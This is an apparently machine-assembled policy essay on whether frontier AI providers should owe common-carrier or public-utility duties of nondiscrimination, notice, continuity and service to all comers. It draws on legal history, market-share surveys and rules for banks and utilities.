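# Should frontier AI assistants owe common-carrier duties of nondiscrimination and continuity?

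## What carriers and utilities owe, and what an AI assistant consists of

A common carrier, such as a railway or telephone company, offers carriage or transmission to the public and must serve all comers on reasonable and equal terms. A public utility, such as an electricity or water company, provides an essential service, often with little competition, and the state regulates its prices, quality and withdrawal of service. Most businesses are neither. A bookshop, for example, can turn a customer away, sell to a friend at half price or close permanently at short notice, within the limits of civil-rights and contract law.

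AI companies are for the most part in the bookshop's position. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are frontier assistants: general-purpose AI products built on the most capable models, which people use through an app or a developer interface. The provider, meaning the company that trains and serves the model (here OpenAI, Anthropic or Google), decides whom to serve, what to charge, how the assistant behaves and when to withdraw an old version. Some people now want the law to treat these companies more like carriers or utilities. That would mean some or all of five duties:

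- to serve any customer who meets reasonable conditions;
- to charge reasonable prices;
- not to discriminate, which means treating similarly situated customers (those alike in the respects that may lawfully justify a difference in treatment) alike in price, access and quality;
- to give notice before changing the terms of the service;
- not to abandon the service, which can mean asking a regulator before ending or reducing it.

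Judges and legislators created these duties at different times to address different abuses, so it is possible to accept some without the others. The last two are awkward to apply to AI, because the model a provider wants to change or withdraw may be one that has turned out to misbehave.

### From the inn to the power station

The law of public trades imposed a duty of care before it gave anyone a right of access. In 1348 the King's Bench heard the case of a ferryman on the Humber who had overloaded his boat with horses, causing the death of a customer's mare. According to Ray's *Off the Rails* (2024), the customer had no obvious claim, because claims in the royal courts ordinarily rested on a sealed contract or the use of force, and this case involved neither. The court held the ferryman liable anyway. Such cases led to the rule that people who offer a trade to the public at large (known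 in law as "holding out") must do the work with care, even if they have made no specific promise. The rule also covered surgeons, smiths and tailors.

Innkeepers are the clearest example of the duty to serve. In *Rex v. Ivens* (1835), an innkeeper had refused a man who arrived after midnight on a Sunday. The court held that the late hour was no excuse, since a traveller out on a bad road at night is the person who most needs to get in. In Brookings' *AI makes the fight for net neutrality even more important* (2024), a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission gives the example of a ferry operator who could take orders from the local lord and discriminate against a farmer whose crop competed with the lord's.

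Scholars dispute how many trades owed this duty. Cherry (2015), in *Historical Distortion*, extends it to blacksmiths, surgeons and bakers, while Ray finds the evidence firm only for innkeepers and carriers. Both agree that in the end only innkeepers and carriers still owed it, and that it did not depend on monopoly. Ray found no sign that courts ever excused an innkeeper because another inn was nearby.

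Price control has a different origin. At the time of *Allnutt v. Inglis* (1810), only the London Dock Company had legal authority to warehouse imported wine, and the court held that a company with such a privilege must charge reasonable rates. Lord Ellenborough, the judge, added that the company could not escape this duty by putting its warehouses to another use while importers had nowhere else to go, but that the duty might lapse if the Crown opened the trade to other warehouses. This is an early form of the rule against abandonment, and Ellenborough made it depend on the company's exclusive right.

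Nondiscrimination and notice took their modern form on the American railways. Standard Oil and other large shippers secretly received rebates of up to 50%, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why the Cloud Should Be a Public Utility*, while farmers and small businesses paid full price. Congress responded in 1887 with the Interstate Commerce Act, reproduced in the National Archives' *Interstate Commerce Act (1887)*. A railway could no longer charge one shipper more than another for a "like and contemporaneous service" under "substantially similar circumstances and conditions", an early version of the test for similarly situated customers. It had to print its rates in type no smaller than ordinary pica and keep copies in every station. It could raise them only after ten days' public notice, but could cut them immediately if it posted the change. Congress thus required advance notice only of changes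 that would hurt customers, a category that is much harder to identify for a model's behaviour than for a price.

The Act also forbade a railway to break up a continuous shipment, unless it stopped in good faith for some necessary purpose. Congress did not add a rule against closing a line altogether until 1920. The National Archives judges the law "not very effective." Its ban on special rates was among the more successful parts, but regulators still struggled to work out which rates were discriminatory. Since that was hard with freight and mileage, equal *quality* of service from an AI model will not be simple to police.

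With the telegraph and telephone, these duties came to cover messages as well as goods. Brookings recounts that the Pacific Telegraph Act of 1860 required operators to transmit messages impartially and in the order they received them. The Communications Act of 1934 imposed similar duties on telephone carriers. As printed in the U.S. Code (2011), Section 201 of the act requires carriers to furnish service "upon reasonable request" and at just and reasonable charges. Section 202 bans "unjust or unreasonable discrimination", which leaves room for discrimination that is just and reasonable. Carriers of goods had also been strictly liable for losses, because a dishonest carrier could collude with robbers and the owner could never prove it. But Ray reports that the Supreme Court declined to hold telegraph companies to that standard.

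Early competition between electricity distribution companies was wasteful, leaving duplicate wires that crisscrossed one another, according to Justin King's *Overcharged* (The Flaw, 2026). States turned to regulatory commissions. Wisconsin set one up for railways in 1905 and gave it power over public utilities in 1907, according to *History of Utility Regulation and Regulatory Agencies*, a guide from NARUC, the regulators' national association. The legal chapter *Authorizing Competition* lists the traditional terms of the bargain between utilities and the state. The company got an exclusive territory, power to take private land and protection from lawsuits for ordinary negligence. In return, it accepted regulation, an obligation to serve and quality standards.

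Banking fits this category more loosely. A bank needs a government charter, but the accompanying rules have aimed mainly to keep deposits safe and payments moving, and much less to make the bank accept every customer. Still, the scholars Morgan Ricks and Lev Menand, whose work the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator publicises, want Congress to return to a public-utility approach to banks.

### Where carriers and utilities part

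Ray separates carriers from utilities by what makes a business subject to each body of law. A traditional carrier holds itself out to carry people or goods for anyone, and the law protects the travellers and shippers who entrust themselves or their property to it. A utility has accepted something that only the state can give, such as a legal monopoly, the use of the streets or public money. In *Haugen v. Albina Light & Water Co.* (1891), a company with the right to dig up city streets argued that it had no duty to supply water, only a duty not to overcharge if it did. The court required it to supply everyone along its mains.

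Railways met both tests, but telephone companies are harder to classify. Ray treats them as utilities because they needed the state's power to take land for their wires, and reserves traditional carrier status for businesses that move people or physical goods. Cherry holds that telephone companies were both common carriers and public utilities, even in the early twentieth century, when they competed with one another.

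Economists, however, usually attribute the regulation of private utilities to market failure and monopoly power, as the Lincoln Institute's *Economic Regulation of Utility Infrastructure* (2024) does. Cherry regards that explanation as a historical mistake, which companies have exploited to argue that competition makes the duties unnecessary. The two accounts are partly compatible. Monopoly is a good reason for a legislature to regulate, and it was often the actual reason, but it did not make a company a carrier or a utility in law. On this view, neither competition nor size alone would determine whether an AI provider owes the duties.

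### The parts of an assistant

An AI assistant is harder to keep running unchanged than a telephone line. In *Can Telecommunications Regulation Inform Emerging Regulatory Approaches To Generative AI?* (2024), David Lawrence, then policy director of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, wrote that telephone networks are passive pipes, whereas a model produces the content itself. Lawrence also noted that OpenAI went from GPT-1 to GPT-4 in five years, while a telephone network gets a major upgrade perhaps once or twice a decade.

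An AI assistant is built on a file of trained weights, a very large collection of numbers that a computer uses to calculate each next piece of a reply. The provider produces the weights by running the model over an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjusting the numbers to improve its predictions of that text, which takes weeks or months. The resulting model can continue a passage of writing but makes a poor assistant, so the provider trains it further. People or other models write and grade sample answers, and the provider adjusts the weights towards the answers that scored well. Much of an assistant's manner, including its habits of refusal, comes from this stage. Because the same numbers produce all of the model's behaviour, a correction aimed at one fault can also change behaviour that nobody was checking.

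The other layers are outside the weights. System instructions are text that the software places before the user's message to specify the model's role and what it should avoid. The provider writes them for a consumer app, but a business customer building its own product usually writes its own. Filters are separate programs that check requests before they reach the model or replies before they reach the user, and can block either. The outermost layer is the app or the API, the programming interface through which a business customer's software uses the model. In this layer, the provider handles accounts, prices and usage limits, and can choose which model answers.

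A provider can change instructions, filters and app settings overnight by editing text or switching on a program. New weights take longer, commonly days or weeks of further training and testing. Once they exist, the provider can switch all its traffic to them in a moment, and back again if it has kept the old ones. Any layer can therefore change for users from one day to the next, but the provider knows about some changes further in advance. It usually has time to warn customers before releasing a retrained model, but may have none when it writes a filter that same day to block a newly found attack. An alignment update, a change meant to make a model behave as intended, can be made by retraining or by changing the instructions or filters.

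Business customers can partly protect themselves against model changes by using a snapshot, a fixed, dated version of a model that they can keep calling until its retirement, when it becomes unavailable to everyone. An alias is a model name that the provider may point to a newer version at any time. In 2024, for example, a customer could ask OpenAI's API for "gpt-4o-2024-05-13" and keep getting the May version, or ask for "gpt-4o" and get whichever version OpenAI had chosen. When OpenAI moved the alias from the May version to the August one, software that used the alias began to run on a different model although its owner had changed nothing. A snapshot fixes only the weights, which the provider still runs on its own machines, and the provider can change the filters around them. People using consumer apps generally can't choose a dated version.

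### The current proposals

The idea of AI as a utility has come from both critics of the industry and the industry itself. Jacobin's *Treat AI Like a Public Utility* (2025) called for regulating AI on the model of electricity. A month later, OpenAI's head of policy proposed treating access to AI as a right (Lehane, 2025, *To get AI right, it should be a right*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the best-known version of the comparison at a BlackRock conference in Washington on 11 March 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance*). He foresaw a future in which "intelligence is a utility, like electricity or water" (Gizmodo, *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility*), and in which people "buy it from us on a meter". His comparison concerns billing and includes no obligation to serve customers or to keep serving them.

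Others have asked for particular duties. Equitable Growth's *The AI Technology Stack* (2025) suggested nondiscrimination rules to stop companies that own leading models from favouring their own applications. "AI Neutrality", which the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator dates to January 2026, also deals with start-ups that depend on those models.

Ganesh Sitaraman's primer *AI as a Public Utility* (26 October 2026) offers the broadest framework, grouping carriers, utilities and similar businesses as "networks, platforms, and utilities". There is no checklist for membership, which Sitaraman compares to a family resemblance. Members tend to supply services that other activities need as inputs. Usually something also limits competition among them: one or a few firms can meet the whole demand efficiently, the service gains value as more people join, firms in the same business must connect with one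 another, or customers find it too costly to switch. The last condition could apply to a company that has built its software around one model.

In the list of goals, Sitaraman counts discrimination between similarly situated users as an unfair commercial practice, alongside high prices and poor quality. Sitaraman puts continuity of service under industrial policy, next to building infrastructure, because other businesses will invest more readily if they can rely on the service they build on. That is a good reason to want reliable AI, but it does not settle whether reliability requires keeping any one model available.

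For Sitaraman, the open questions are which layers of the AI industry warrant regulation and which tools suit each. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 article by Narechania and Sitaraman, counts four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. These industry layers are different from the parts of an assistant. The tools the article considers include separating businesses at different layers, open access, rate regulation and rules that make systems work together.

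Family resemblance is a loose test, and Sitaraman's own examples range from railways to slaughterhouses and blacksmiths. Ray, who thinks the doctrine has been confused since *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), would object to that looseness. In *Munn*, the Supreme Court allowed regulation of any property put to a use "in which the public has an interest".

Ziad Reslan, Kim Malfacini and Chen (2026), in *Access to Generative AI*, a Lawfare essay of 17 November, start from the user's situation, not the provider's. They argue that a new technology often begins as a privilege, and that access becomes a right once people without it can no longer take a meaningful part in society. They ask whether generative AI is on that path. If it is, the case for a duty to serve grows stronger. The case for a duty to keep a particular model running gains less, because people could in principle exercise a right to AI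 through a newer model or a competitor's.

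## Do AI assistants meet the tests for these duties?

A common carrier can owe duties even if no legislature has acted. According to Ray, anyone it refuses to serve on equal terms can sue it under the common law. If courts classified OpenAI as a common carrier, people it had turned away could sue without waiting for Congress.

Courts have never agreed on how to tell a common carrier from other businesses. In 2021, Justice Clarence Thomas listed three justifications that courts and scholars have offered for treating a company as a common carrier: it has substantial market power, it holds itself out as open to the public, and its business has become a matter of public concern. Another test, from communications law, is whether the company delivers the customer's message unchanged.

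In *Uncommon Carriage*, Blake Reid (2024) doubts that any single test could work, because the United States has never had one coherent body of common-carrier law. Lawmakers wrote separate rules for telephones, broadcasting, cable television and internet access, each in response to the circumstances of the time. Reid separates three questions that people tend to confuse: which companies are carriers, what rules they must follow, and how far the First Amendment lets the government impose those rules.

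Texas shows how easily the three are merged. In 2021 its legislature declared the largest social media platforms common carriers "by virtue of their market dominance" and barred them from removing posts for the viewpoint expressed. Judge Andrew Oldham of the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, then used carrier doctrine to support finding the ban constitutional. Reid's separation of them is useful for AI because a company can owe one duty without owing the others. A court could find that ChatGPT is open to everyone and still have no reason to make OpenAI keep an old model running. The constitutional question arises mainly for rules about what an assistant must say, and much less for rules about prices or notice.

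### Open to all comers

In 1976 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled, in a case that NARUC brought against the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), that holding out to the public means serving all potential customers indifferently. The court said that a company is not a common carrier if it decides case by case whether and on what terms to deal with customers.

The consumer apps come close to this description. Almost anyone in a supported country can open an account and pay the listed price. Small API customers also sign up online and pay published prices, but the largest customers negotiate their own contracts, which looks more like private dealing.

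Providers could answer that they serve only people who accept their usage policies. The Eleventh Circuit accepted a similar argument about social media in 2022, when it held that platforms are not common carriers, partly because their users must accept rules about content. Judge Oldham replied that the test is whether a company offers the same terms to everyone. His view is more convincing on this point, since a railway could otherwise escape its duties by printing a refusal clause on its tickets.

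Being open to the public does little to distinguish common carriers from other businesses, since supermarkets are open to everyone too. Carriers are distinct because they transport people or goods, and an AI model transports neither. The closest thing to an argument for extending the category to AI assistants is based on the purpose of the old rules. They protected people who entrusted themselves or their property to strangers, and AI users now share medical histories and company secrets. That is a good reason to require providers to protect this information, but a weaker reason to require them to accept every customer.

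### Carrying a message unchanged

In a second 1976 case between the same parties, the Washington court added that a communications company is a common carrier only if its customers send messages of their own design and choosing. Congress wrote a similar idea into the Communications Act in 1996. The Act defines telecommunications as transmitting information of the user's choosing, between points the user specifies, "without change in the form or content". It defines an information service as offering a capability for generating, storing, transforming, retrieving or otherwise handling information through telecommunications. The FCC may treat a company as a common carrier only to the extent that it provides telecommunications services.

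The fight over net neutrality, the principle that an internet provider should not block or slow particular websites, depended on this distinction. In 2014 the Washington court struck down the FCC's rules against blocking and discrimination because the agency had imposed carrier duties on companies it had classified as information services. The FCC reclassified broadband as telecommunications in 2015, reversed that decision in 2017 and restored it in 2024.

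On 2 January 2025, in *Ohio Telecom Association v. FCC*, the Sixth Circuit decided how to classify broadband itself instead of leaving the choice to the FCC. Courts had previously deferred to the agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, which allowed opposite classifications to survive, but the Supreme Court had abolished that kind of deference in June 2024. The Sixth Circuit held that a broadband company provides an information service because it offers customers a capability to retrieve information held elsewhere, even though other people created that information. The FCC therefore had no authority to impose its neutrality rules.

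AI models are easier to classify as information services than broadband is. A broadband company mostly passes data along, yet its service was still classified as an information service rather than common carriage. A model composes a new reply, and "generating" is the first word in Congress's list of what an information service does. An AI agent that sends an email exactly as its user dictated it comes closer to carriage, but even then the email and broadband companies carry the message.

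The decision is a serious obstacle to FCC regulation of assistants under the agency's existing powers, but Congress could still pass a new law. The decision also leaves open who is a carrier at common law. Ray groups internet providers with utilities regardless of their statutory classification.

### How much of a monopoly?

Ray would reject market power as a reason to treat technology companies as carriers, though it is a common argument. Ray's "twin tracks", carriers and utilities, come from the law before the states ratified the Fourteenth Amendment in 1868, when size alone did not make a company either one. The date matters because carriers may have weaker free-speech rights than other companies. If a legislature could define any dominant company as a carrier, it could use that definition to take away the company's free-speech rights. AI providers hold no state privilege of the kind that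 makes a company a utility, although large public subsidies might change that.

This argument concerns constitutional status. It does not show that market power is a bad reason for Congress to pass an ordinary law on prices or access, so the facts about competition still matter.

The strongest claim is that AI is a natural monopoly, a market that one company can supply more cheaply than two. Narechania argued in 2022 that machine learning fits this definition. Training a model is a large fixed cost and answering one more question is cheap, so the average cost falls as use grows. A popular product also collects more data from its users, which the company can use to improve it and attract more users. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), Vipra and Korinek also saw a tendency towards natural monopoly among the most capable models.

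The main reply, Goldstein and Salib's *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026), argues that the fixed cost is small compared with the size of the market. It gives rough figures of $1 billion for training a model like GPT-5 and $5 billion for answering ChatGPT's users. If those users were the whole market, one company could serve it for $6 billion, while two companies that each trained a model and divided the users would spend $7 billion. On these numbers AI is a natural monopoly in the strict sense, but only a mild one. A second company adds about a sixth to the total cost, and competition could easily save customers more than that. The figures cover one training run and leave out the research behind it, so the true cost of duplication is higher.

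Goldstein and Salib also argue that no leader can stay far ahead. The cost of training a model to a given standard halves about every eight months, and each further gain at the frontier takes far more computing than the last, so training a model slightly worse than the best is cheap. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model for just over $5 million, again without counting research, while GPT-4, an older and weaker model, had cost more than $100 million. The data loop matters less now that developers improve models largely through reinforcement learning, which depends more on well-designed problems than on users. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems with checkable answers, and the developers adjust its weights towards the attempts that succeed.

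V3 is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its weights and run it. Meta and Alibaba also release such models, which Goldstein and Salib estimate are about six months behind the frontier. Open weights affect continuity as well as price, because a business that has downloaded a model can keep running it for as long as it likes.

### Who buys what, and how easily they switch

The spending figures are less reassuring. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) reports that Anthropic received 40% of business spending on model APIs in 2025, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. These numbers come from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. Menlo's report, *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), surveyed about 500 American business decision-makers and estimated the shares from how much of each company's AI work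 ran on each model. It weighted the answers by the scale of the applications and compared the results with published financial figures. *AI Neutrality* also gives the size of the API market as $37 billion, but that is Menlo's total for all business spending on generative AI, of which APIs accounted for $12.5 billion.

Another investor, Andreessen Horowitz, which has a stake in OpenAI, found a different leader when it surveyed 100 executives at very large companies. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) puts OpenAI's share of spending on models at about 56%. Each firm's survey favoured the company it had invested in. The samples may explain much of the difference, since Andreessen Horowitz left out start-ups that make AI coding tools, and coding is where Anthropic is strongest. Both surveys are about a year old, and neither shows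 a single company in control.

The lead changed hands quickly in Menlo's series. OpenAI's share of business spending fell from 50% in 2023 to 27% in 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12% to 40%. But the combined share of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google rose from 69% to 88%. Open-weight models had made little difference. Menlo Ventures (2025) found that DeepSeek, a cheap and nearly equal alternative, accounted for just 1% of business use in mid-2025.

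They may have preferred the leading models or found it hard to leave. There is evidence for both. According to Wang and colleagues, 81% of the companies surveyed were using or testing three or more families of models, up from 68% less than a year earlier. Menlo's 2024 report, which Simon Willison (2024) quoted, described some businesses moving from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet when Claude became the best model available. But Wang and colleagues also write that switching costs are rising, and many of OpenAI's customers have stayed on older models that still work well enough.

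A company that uses three providers also may not be able to replace any one of them. It may use Claude for code and an OpenAI model for customer support, with instructions tuned to each. Goldstein and Salib think such differences protect against monopoly, since no one company can satisfy everybody. But they also make a provider harder to replace for the customers who prefer it. When Anthropic cut off the coding tool Windsurf in June 2025, some of Windsurf's users left for its competitors, even though it also offered models from other companies.

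### The case for covering AI despite competition

Narechania and Sitaraman, in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, base their case more on the structure of the industry than on any one company's share. They reject the objection that AI changes too fast to regulate, arguing that the models change quickly but the supply chain does not, so lawmakers can already identify the likely abuses. Menlo's figures partly fit that description, since the leader changed but the combined share of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google grew. Narechania and Sitaraman want rules in advance because antitrust suits come after the harm, can take years and deal with one case at a time. They also expect such rules to help innovation by protecting the smaller companies that build on the models.

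They argue that open models do not solve the problem, because companies release them with varying restrictions and whoever runs one still needs chips and cloud computing, which a few companies control. They cite reports that put Nvidia's share of the market for AI chips at between 80% and 95%. They are right about chips, but that is a better reason to regulate chips and cloud computing than to regulate models.

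In another reply to the competition argument, Ramzanali and Rajan say that a succession of short leads could amount to a "serial monopoly", in which each leader exploits its customers for the months it is ahead. A small lead might also grow into a lasting one, especially if models become better than people at improving models. Goldstein and Salib agree that a leader may earn unusually high profits for a while, but they think this is good because the profits pay for the next round of research and competitors soon erode them. They draw on the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who found that companies innovate most when they face enough competition to push them but not so much that they cannot profit.

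This disagreement is fairly narrow, because Goldstein and Salib argue against regulated prices and quality standards, which could shrink the reward for innovation. A rule against favouring one's own products would shrink it much less. And a start-up that depends on the best coding model may not survive six months without it, even in a market that looks competitive over three years. Serial monopoly is therefore a reasonable argument for equal treatment but a poor one for price control, since a regulator could easily take longer to set a price than the leading model stays ahead. It is also a weak argument for a duty of continuity, because a model has usually lost any monopoly long before its provider retires it.

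### An essential input

American antitrust law has its own version of the public-concern test, the essential facilities doctrine. Sitaraman (2026), in *The Public Utility Tradition in Antitrust Remedies*, describes it as requiring the owner of an essential enterprise that is hard to replicate to serve users on fair terms. Sitaraman reads the doctrine as applying to public utilities that legislators have not yet regulated. It is an insecure legal basis for these duties, because the Supreme Court remarked in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) that it had never recognised the doctrine.

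AI models as a group may well be becoming essential. Ramzanali and Rajan estimate that about half the start-ups that Y Combinator funded in two recent intakes were building AI applications, most of them on other companies' models. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) add in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* that the providers also build, buy and invest in applications, and so compete with the start-ups that depend on them.

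But a service can be essential even if no single supplier is. Households can usually get electricity through only one set of wires, while a business that needs AI just as badly may have several providers to choose from. The doctrine would fit better if one provider's model became and remained the only one good enough for some important kind of work.

### What access rules leave out

Julie Cohen raises a different objection in *Public Utility for What?*, arguing that utility regulation is good at giving people access to a service but bad at changing the service itself. Cohen is concerned that generative AI models present invented information as fact and sometimes produce amoral or antisocial material. Cohen attributes both faults largely to the training data, much of which comes from online platforms that encourage certain kinds of content to hold people's attention and collect data about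 them. A nondiscrimination rule would give customers equal access to the models without correcting either fault.

Cohen compares this with electricity. Utility regulation dealt with rates and access, but largely left companies to decide where the power came from. Separate laws such as the Clean Air Act limited power-plant pollution. For AI, Cohen proposes mandatory disclosure about training datasets, along with rules modelled on the regulation of hazardous chemicals.

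Cohen thinks wider access to data centres and computing power is a good idea and does not oppose access rules, but argues that they miss the main harms. That objection is correct as far as it goes, because we should not expect equal treatment to make a model truthful. But Cohen may put too much weight on data. If Goldstein and Salib are right about reinforcement learning, some faults will come from badly chosen rewards, and access rules would not fix those either.

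A continuity duty to keep old models available could give providers and their customers a stake in models that need correcting. Something similar has happened in electricity, where some of the loudest opponents of redesigning the grid to cut carbon emissions have been companies that the existing regulations protected.

### The API and the consumer app

Of the two products, the API is the stronger candidate for regulation as a utility. Its customers build businesses on it, and the few sellers that earn most of the revenue also compete with those customers. They are like a railway that owns a coal mine and can carry its own coal on better terms than a rival's. This is a good reason for Congress to consider a nondiscrimination rule, even though the API fails the message test and its providers have no monopoly.

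The other duties need separate justification. There is little reason to control prices while competition is pushing them down. Goldstein and Salib note that OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens (fragments of words) for its o3 model, and $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5 in August 2025. The evidence on switching supports requiring notice so that customers have time to move, but it does not show that they need the old model indefinitely.

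The consumer app passes the openness test more clearly, but the economic case for imposing the duties on it is weaker. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, but the spending surveys cover businesses, so they do not show how consumers divide their use among assistants. Someone OpenAI turns away can open a free Gemini account in minutes, although they may lose their saved conversations. OpenAI also has less reason to treat some users worse than others, because most of them are not its competitors.

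For the app, the innkeeper is a better analogy than the electricity company. The innkeeper's duty rested on the traveller's need, not on monopoly. If AI becomes something that people cannot reasonably do without, the same argument would support a duty to serve them. That duty would not entitle them to a particular AI model, just as the traveller could not insist on a particular room.

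## The duty to serve: whom may a provider refuse?

Innkeepers had a duty to serve travellers, but they could always turn people away if the inn was full, or if the person was disorderly or would not pay. Legislators have since turned similar limits into detailed rules for electricity and bank accounts, covering who qualifies, what counts as a good reason to refuse, and what a company must do before it cuts someone off. A duty to serve for AI assistants would need the same detail, because a bare rule that OpenAI must serve everyone would require it to keep serving people it had caught writing malware.

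### Opening an account

New York's rules for household gas and electricity impose a strong duty to serve. A utility must normally connect a residential applicant within five business days, and it has no right to ask what the electricity is for. It can make service conditional on payment of an old debt, but it must let the applicant pay in instalments. If it refuses, it must give its reasons in writing, explain how the applicant can qualify, and mention the right to a review by the state's Public Service Commission.

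Bank accounts are a closer comparison for AI because banks have to ask what their customers are doing. A 2014 EU directive gives consumers legally resident in the Union, including asylum seekers and people with no fixed address, a right to a basic payment account. The bank must open the account or refuse within ten business days of receiving a complete application. It must refuse if opening the account would break the rules against money laundering, and a member country may let it refuse someone who already has a usable account in that country. The bank must give a rejected applicant written reasons, unless disclosing them would endanger national security or break the money-laundering rules.

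A country can comply with the directive without requiring every bank to take part, as long as enough banks offer the accounts for every consumer to get one. A similar rule for AI would give people a right to some capable assistant. Someone banned from Claude would have no claim against Anthropic if they could still use Gemini. Such a rule suits a market with several good providers.

No such right exists for AI. *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (Crowcroft, Sofia and colleagues, 2025) points out that the EU's AI Act puts duties on providers but does not guarantee anyone access. The paper argues that the right should exist because companies train their models largely on knowledge the public produced, and it compares the models to public libraries. It also raises the concern that people who can pay for premium AI will overtake people who spent years acquiring a skill. These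 are reasons for the state to ensure that everyone has some access, perhaps at public expense. They do less to show that a particular company must accept a particular customer, and even public libraries expel readers who damage books.

AI providers currently set their own conditions for service, including a minimum age, a supported country, payment for the better models and acceptance of a usage policy. In September 2025 Anthropic also barred any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from unsupported regions such as China, wherever the customer operates. The EU directive also uses residence as a condition, but a rule about owners is harder to defend because a German subsidiary of a Chinese group may be obeying every law in Germany. Anthropic's reason was that a foreign government could compel such a company to share data or help its military. That risk is plausible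 for some customers and remote for others, so a duty to serve would probably require Anthropic to let a refused company show that its risk was remote. If a government imposed the limit through sanctions or export controls, Anthropic could simply comply, as a bank does with the money-laundering rules.

### Cutting a customer off

A New York utility must send a final notice at least 15 days before disconnecting a household for an unpaid bill. It can disconnect only during working hours from Monday to Thursday, so that the customer has a chance to pay and be reconnected before the weekend. If a doctor certifies that someone in the home has a serious medical condition, the utility must postpone the cut-off for 30 days, and the doctor can renew the certificate.

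The US Constitution gives customers little protection against being cut off by a private provider. In *Memphis Light, Gas & Water Division v. Craft* (1978), the Supreme Court held that a city-owned utility must tell customers how to dispute a bill before cutting them off. But in *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison* (1974), it had held that a privately owned utility did not owe its customers constitutional due process, even if the state had given it a monopoly. If a private electricity monopoly is exempt, OpenAI surely is too. Any right to notice or an appeal would have to come from a statute or a contract.

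The EU directive allows a bank to close a basic account on its own initiative for only five reasons. The bank can close the account immediately if the customer deliberately used it for crime, or lied to get it when the truth would have disqualified them. The bank must give two months' notice if the customer has moved out of the EU, opened another account, or left the basic account unused for two years.

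In 2023 the British private bank Coutts closed the account of the politician Nigel Farage after one of its committees had discussed his views, and the government promised customers stronger protection. For contracts made since 28 April 2026, a bank or payment company must generally give 90 days' notice before ending the service, up from two months, and explain why in enough detail for the customer to understand. There are exceptions, including for suspected serious crime. Customers can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service. A bank can still close an account for commercial reasons.

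American policy focuses on banks' reasons for refusing customers. President Trump's order of 7 August 2025 addressed "debanking", the closing or refusal of accounts for political or religious reasons or because a bank dislikes a lawful business. It told regulators to stop treating damage to a bank's reputation as a risk they supervise, and called for decisions based on "individualized, objective, and risk-based analyses". In December 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, published preliminary findings that the nine largest had restricted lawful industries such as coal, firearms and tobacco. The order instructs federal agencies but gives no one a right to an account. Its standard would be demanding for AI companies if Congress applied it to them, because their usage policies prohibit some lawful activities for everyone without assessing individual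 customers.

AI companies' own procedures protect users much less. OpenAI's 2025 terms of use let it close an account if the customer broke its rules, if the law required it, or if the customer's use could harm OpenAI or anyone else. Anthropic's consumer terms from the same year let it suspend people without notice if it believed they had broken the terms. Both companies accept appeals but decide them internally. A New York household can go to the state commission and a British bank customer can go to the ombudsman, while a banned ChatGPT user has little choice but to ask OpenAI again or sue.

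The EU's approach of matching notice to the reason for ending service would transfer well to AI assistants. A provider that finds someone using its model to break into a hospital's computers should be able to stop them immediately, and may need to keep its detection method secret. Withdrawing from a country or ceasing to serve a category of customer is less urgent, so the provider could give those customers several weeks' notice and a chance to download their data at almost no risk to anyone. An outside appeal matters most for immediate bans, because the provider acts before hearing the customer's side and its automated checks will sometimes have flagged an innocent person.

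### When there is not enough to go round

Even a utility with a legal obligation to serve sometimes refuses. In March 2023 AEP Ohio, an electricity company, stopped accepting requests to connect new data centres around Columbus because it forecast more demand than its network could carry. According to Knowledge Problem's *Paying for Power in the Age of AI*, the pause put on hold more than 50 projects requesting a total of over 30 gigawatts, nearly three times the peak demand of New York City.

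In mid-2025 a special tariff replaced the pause. A data centre of 25 megawatts or more must now sign a 12-year contract and pay for at least 85% of the capacity it reserves, even if it uses less. The tariff also penalises leaving early and requires load studies. AEP Ohio said the terms protect its other customers, who would otherwise pay for unused power lines.

So scarcity suspended the duty only temporarily, and the company then resumed serving applicants on published terms. The episode also shows the risk of trusting a company's own account of what it can supply. AEP Ohio later cut its forecast from about 30 gigawatts to about 13, and critics concluded that it had imposed harsh terms because of an exaggerated shortage. Knowledge Problem reports a chilling effect on investment. The lower forecast does not prove the critics right, because requiring applicants to commit money was partly meant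 to discourage speculative projects.

AI providers ration computing power in much the same way. In August 2025 Anthropic introduced weekly limits for Claude subscribers, partly because some were running its coding tool around the clock. Crowcroft and colleagues expect access to shrink as demand grows, through higher prices for better tiers, usage limits, regional restrictions and preferential deals for institutions. Their estimate of future demand, 88 billion requests per second from phones alone, is a poor guide because it assumes that 1.47 billion people each send 60 requests a second at the same time.

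A usage limit that applies to everyone on the same plan is easy to reconcile with a duty to serve, because it is more like an inn being full than an inn refusing a guest. The harder case is a provider that claims to be short of capacity when it turns away one unwelcome customer. A regulator could ask the provider to publish its limits and show that it applies them evenly, which is much easier than working out how many chips it has to spare.

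### One model in two forms

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model as two products, described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. An earlier Mythos model had already gone to selected users. According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic announced in April that it would deploy that model for defensive cybersecurity and later gave government partners access.

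A hospital's security team might ask a model whether an attacker could exploit a flaw in the hospital's software, and an attacker might type exactly the same request. The model usually can't tell them apart from the words alone, so a provider that serves everyone has to choose between blocking the hospital and helping the attacker. Vetting avoids this choice by checking who the customer is before the conversation starts.

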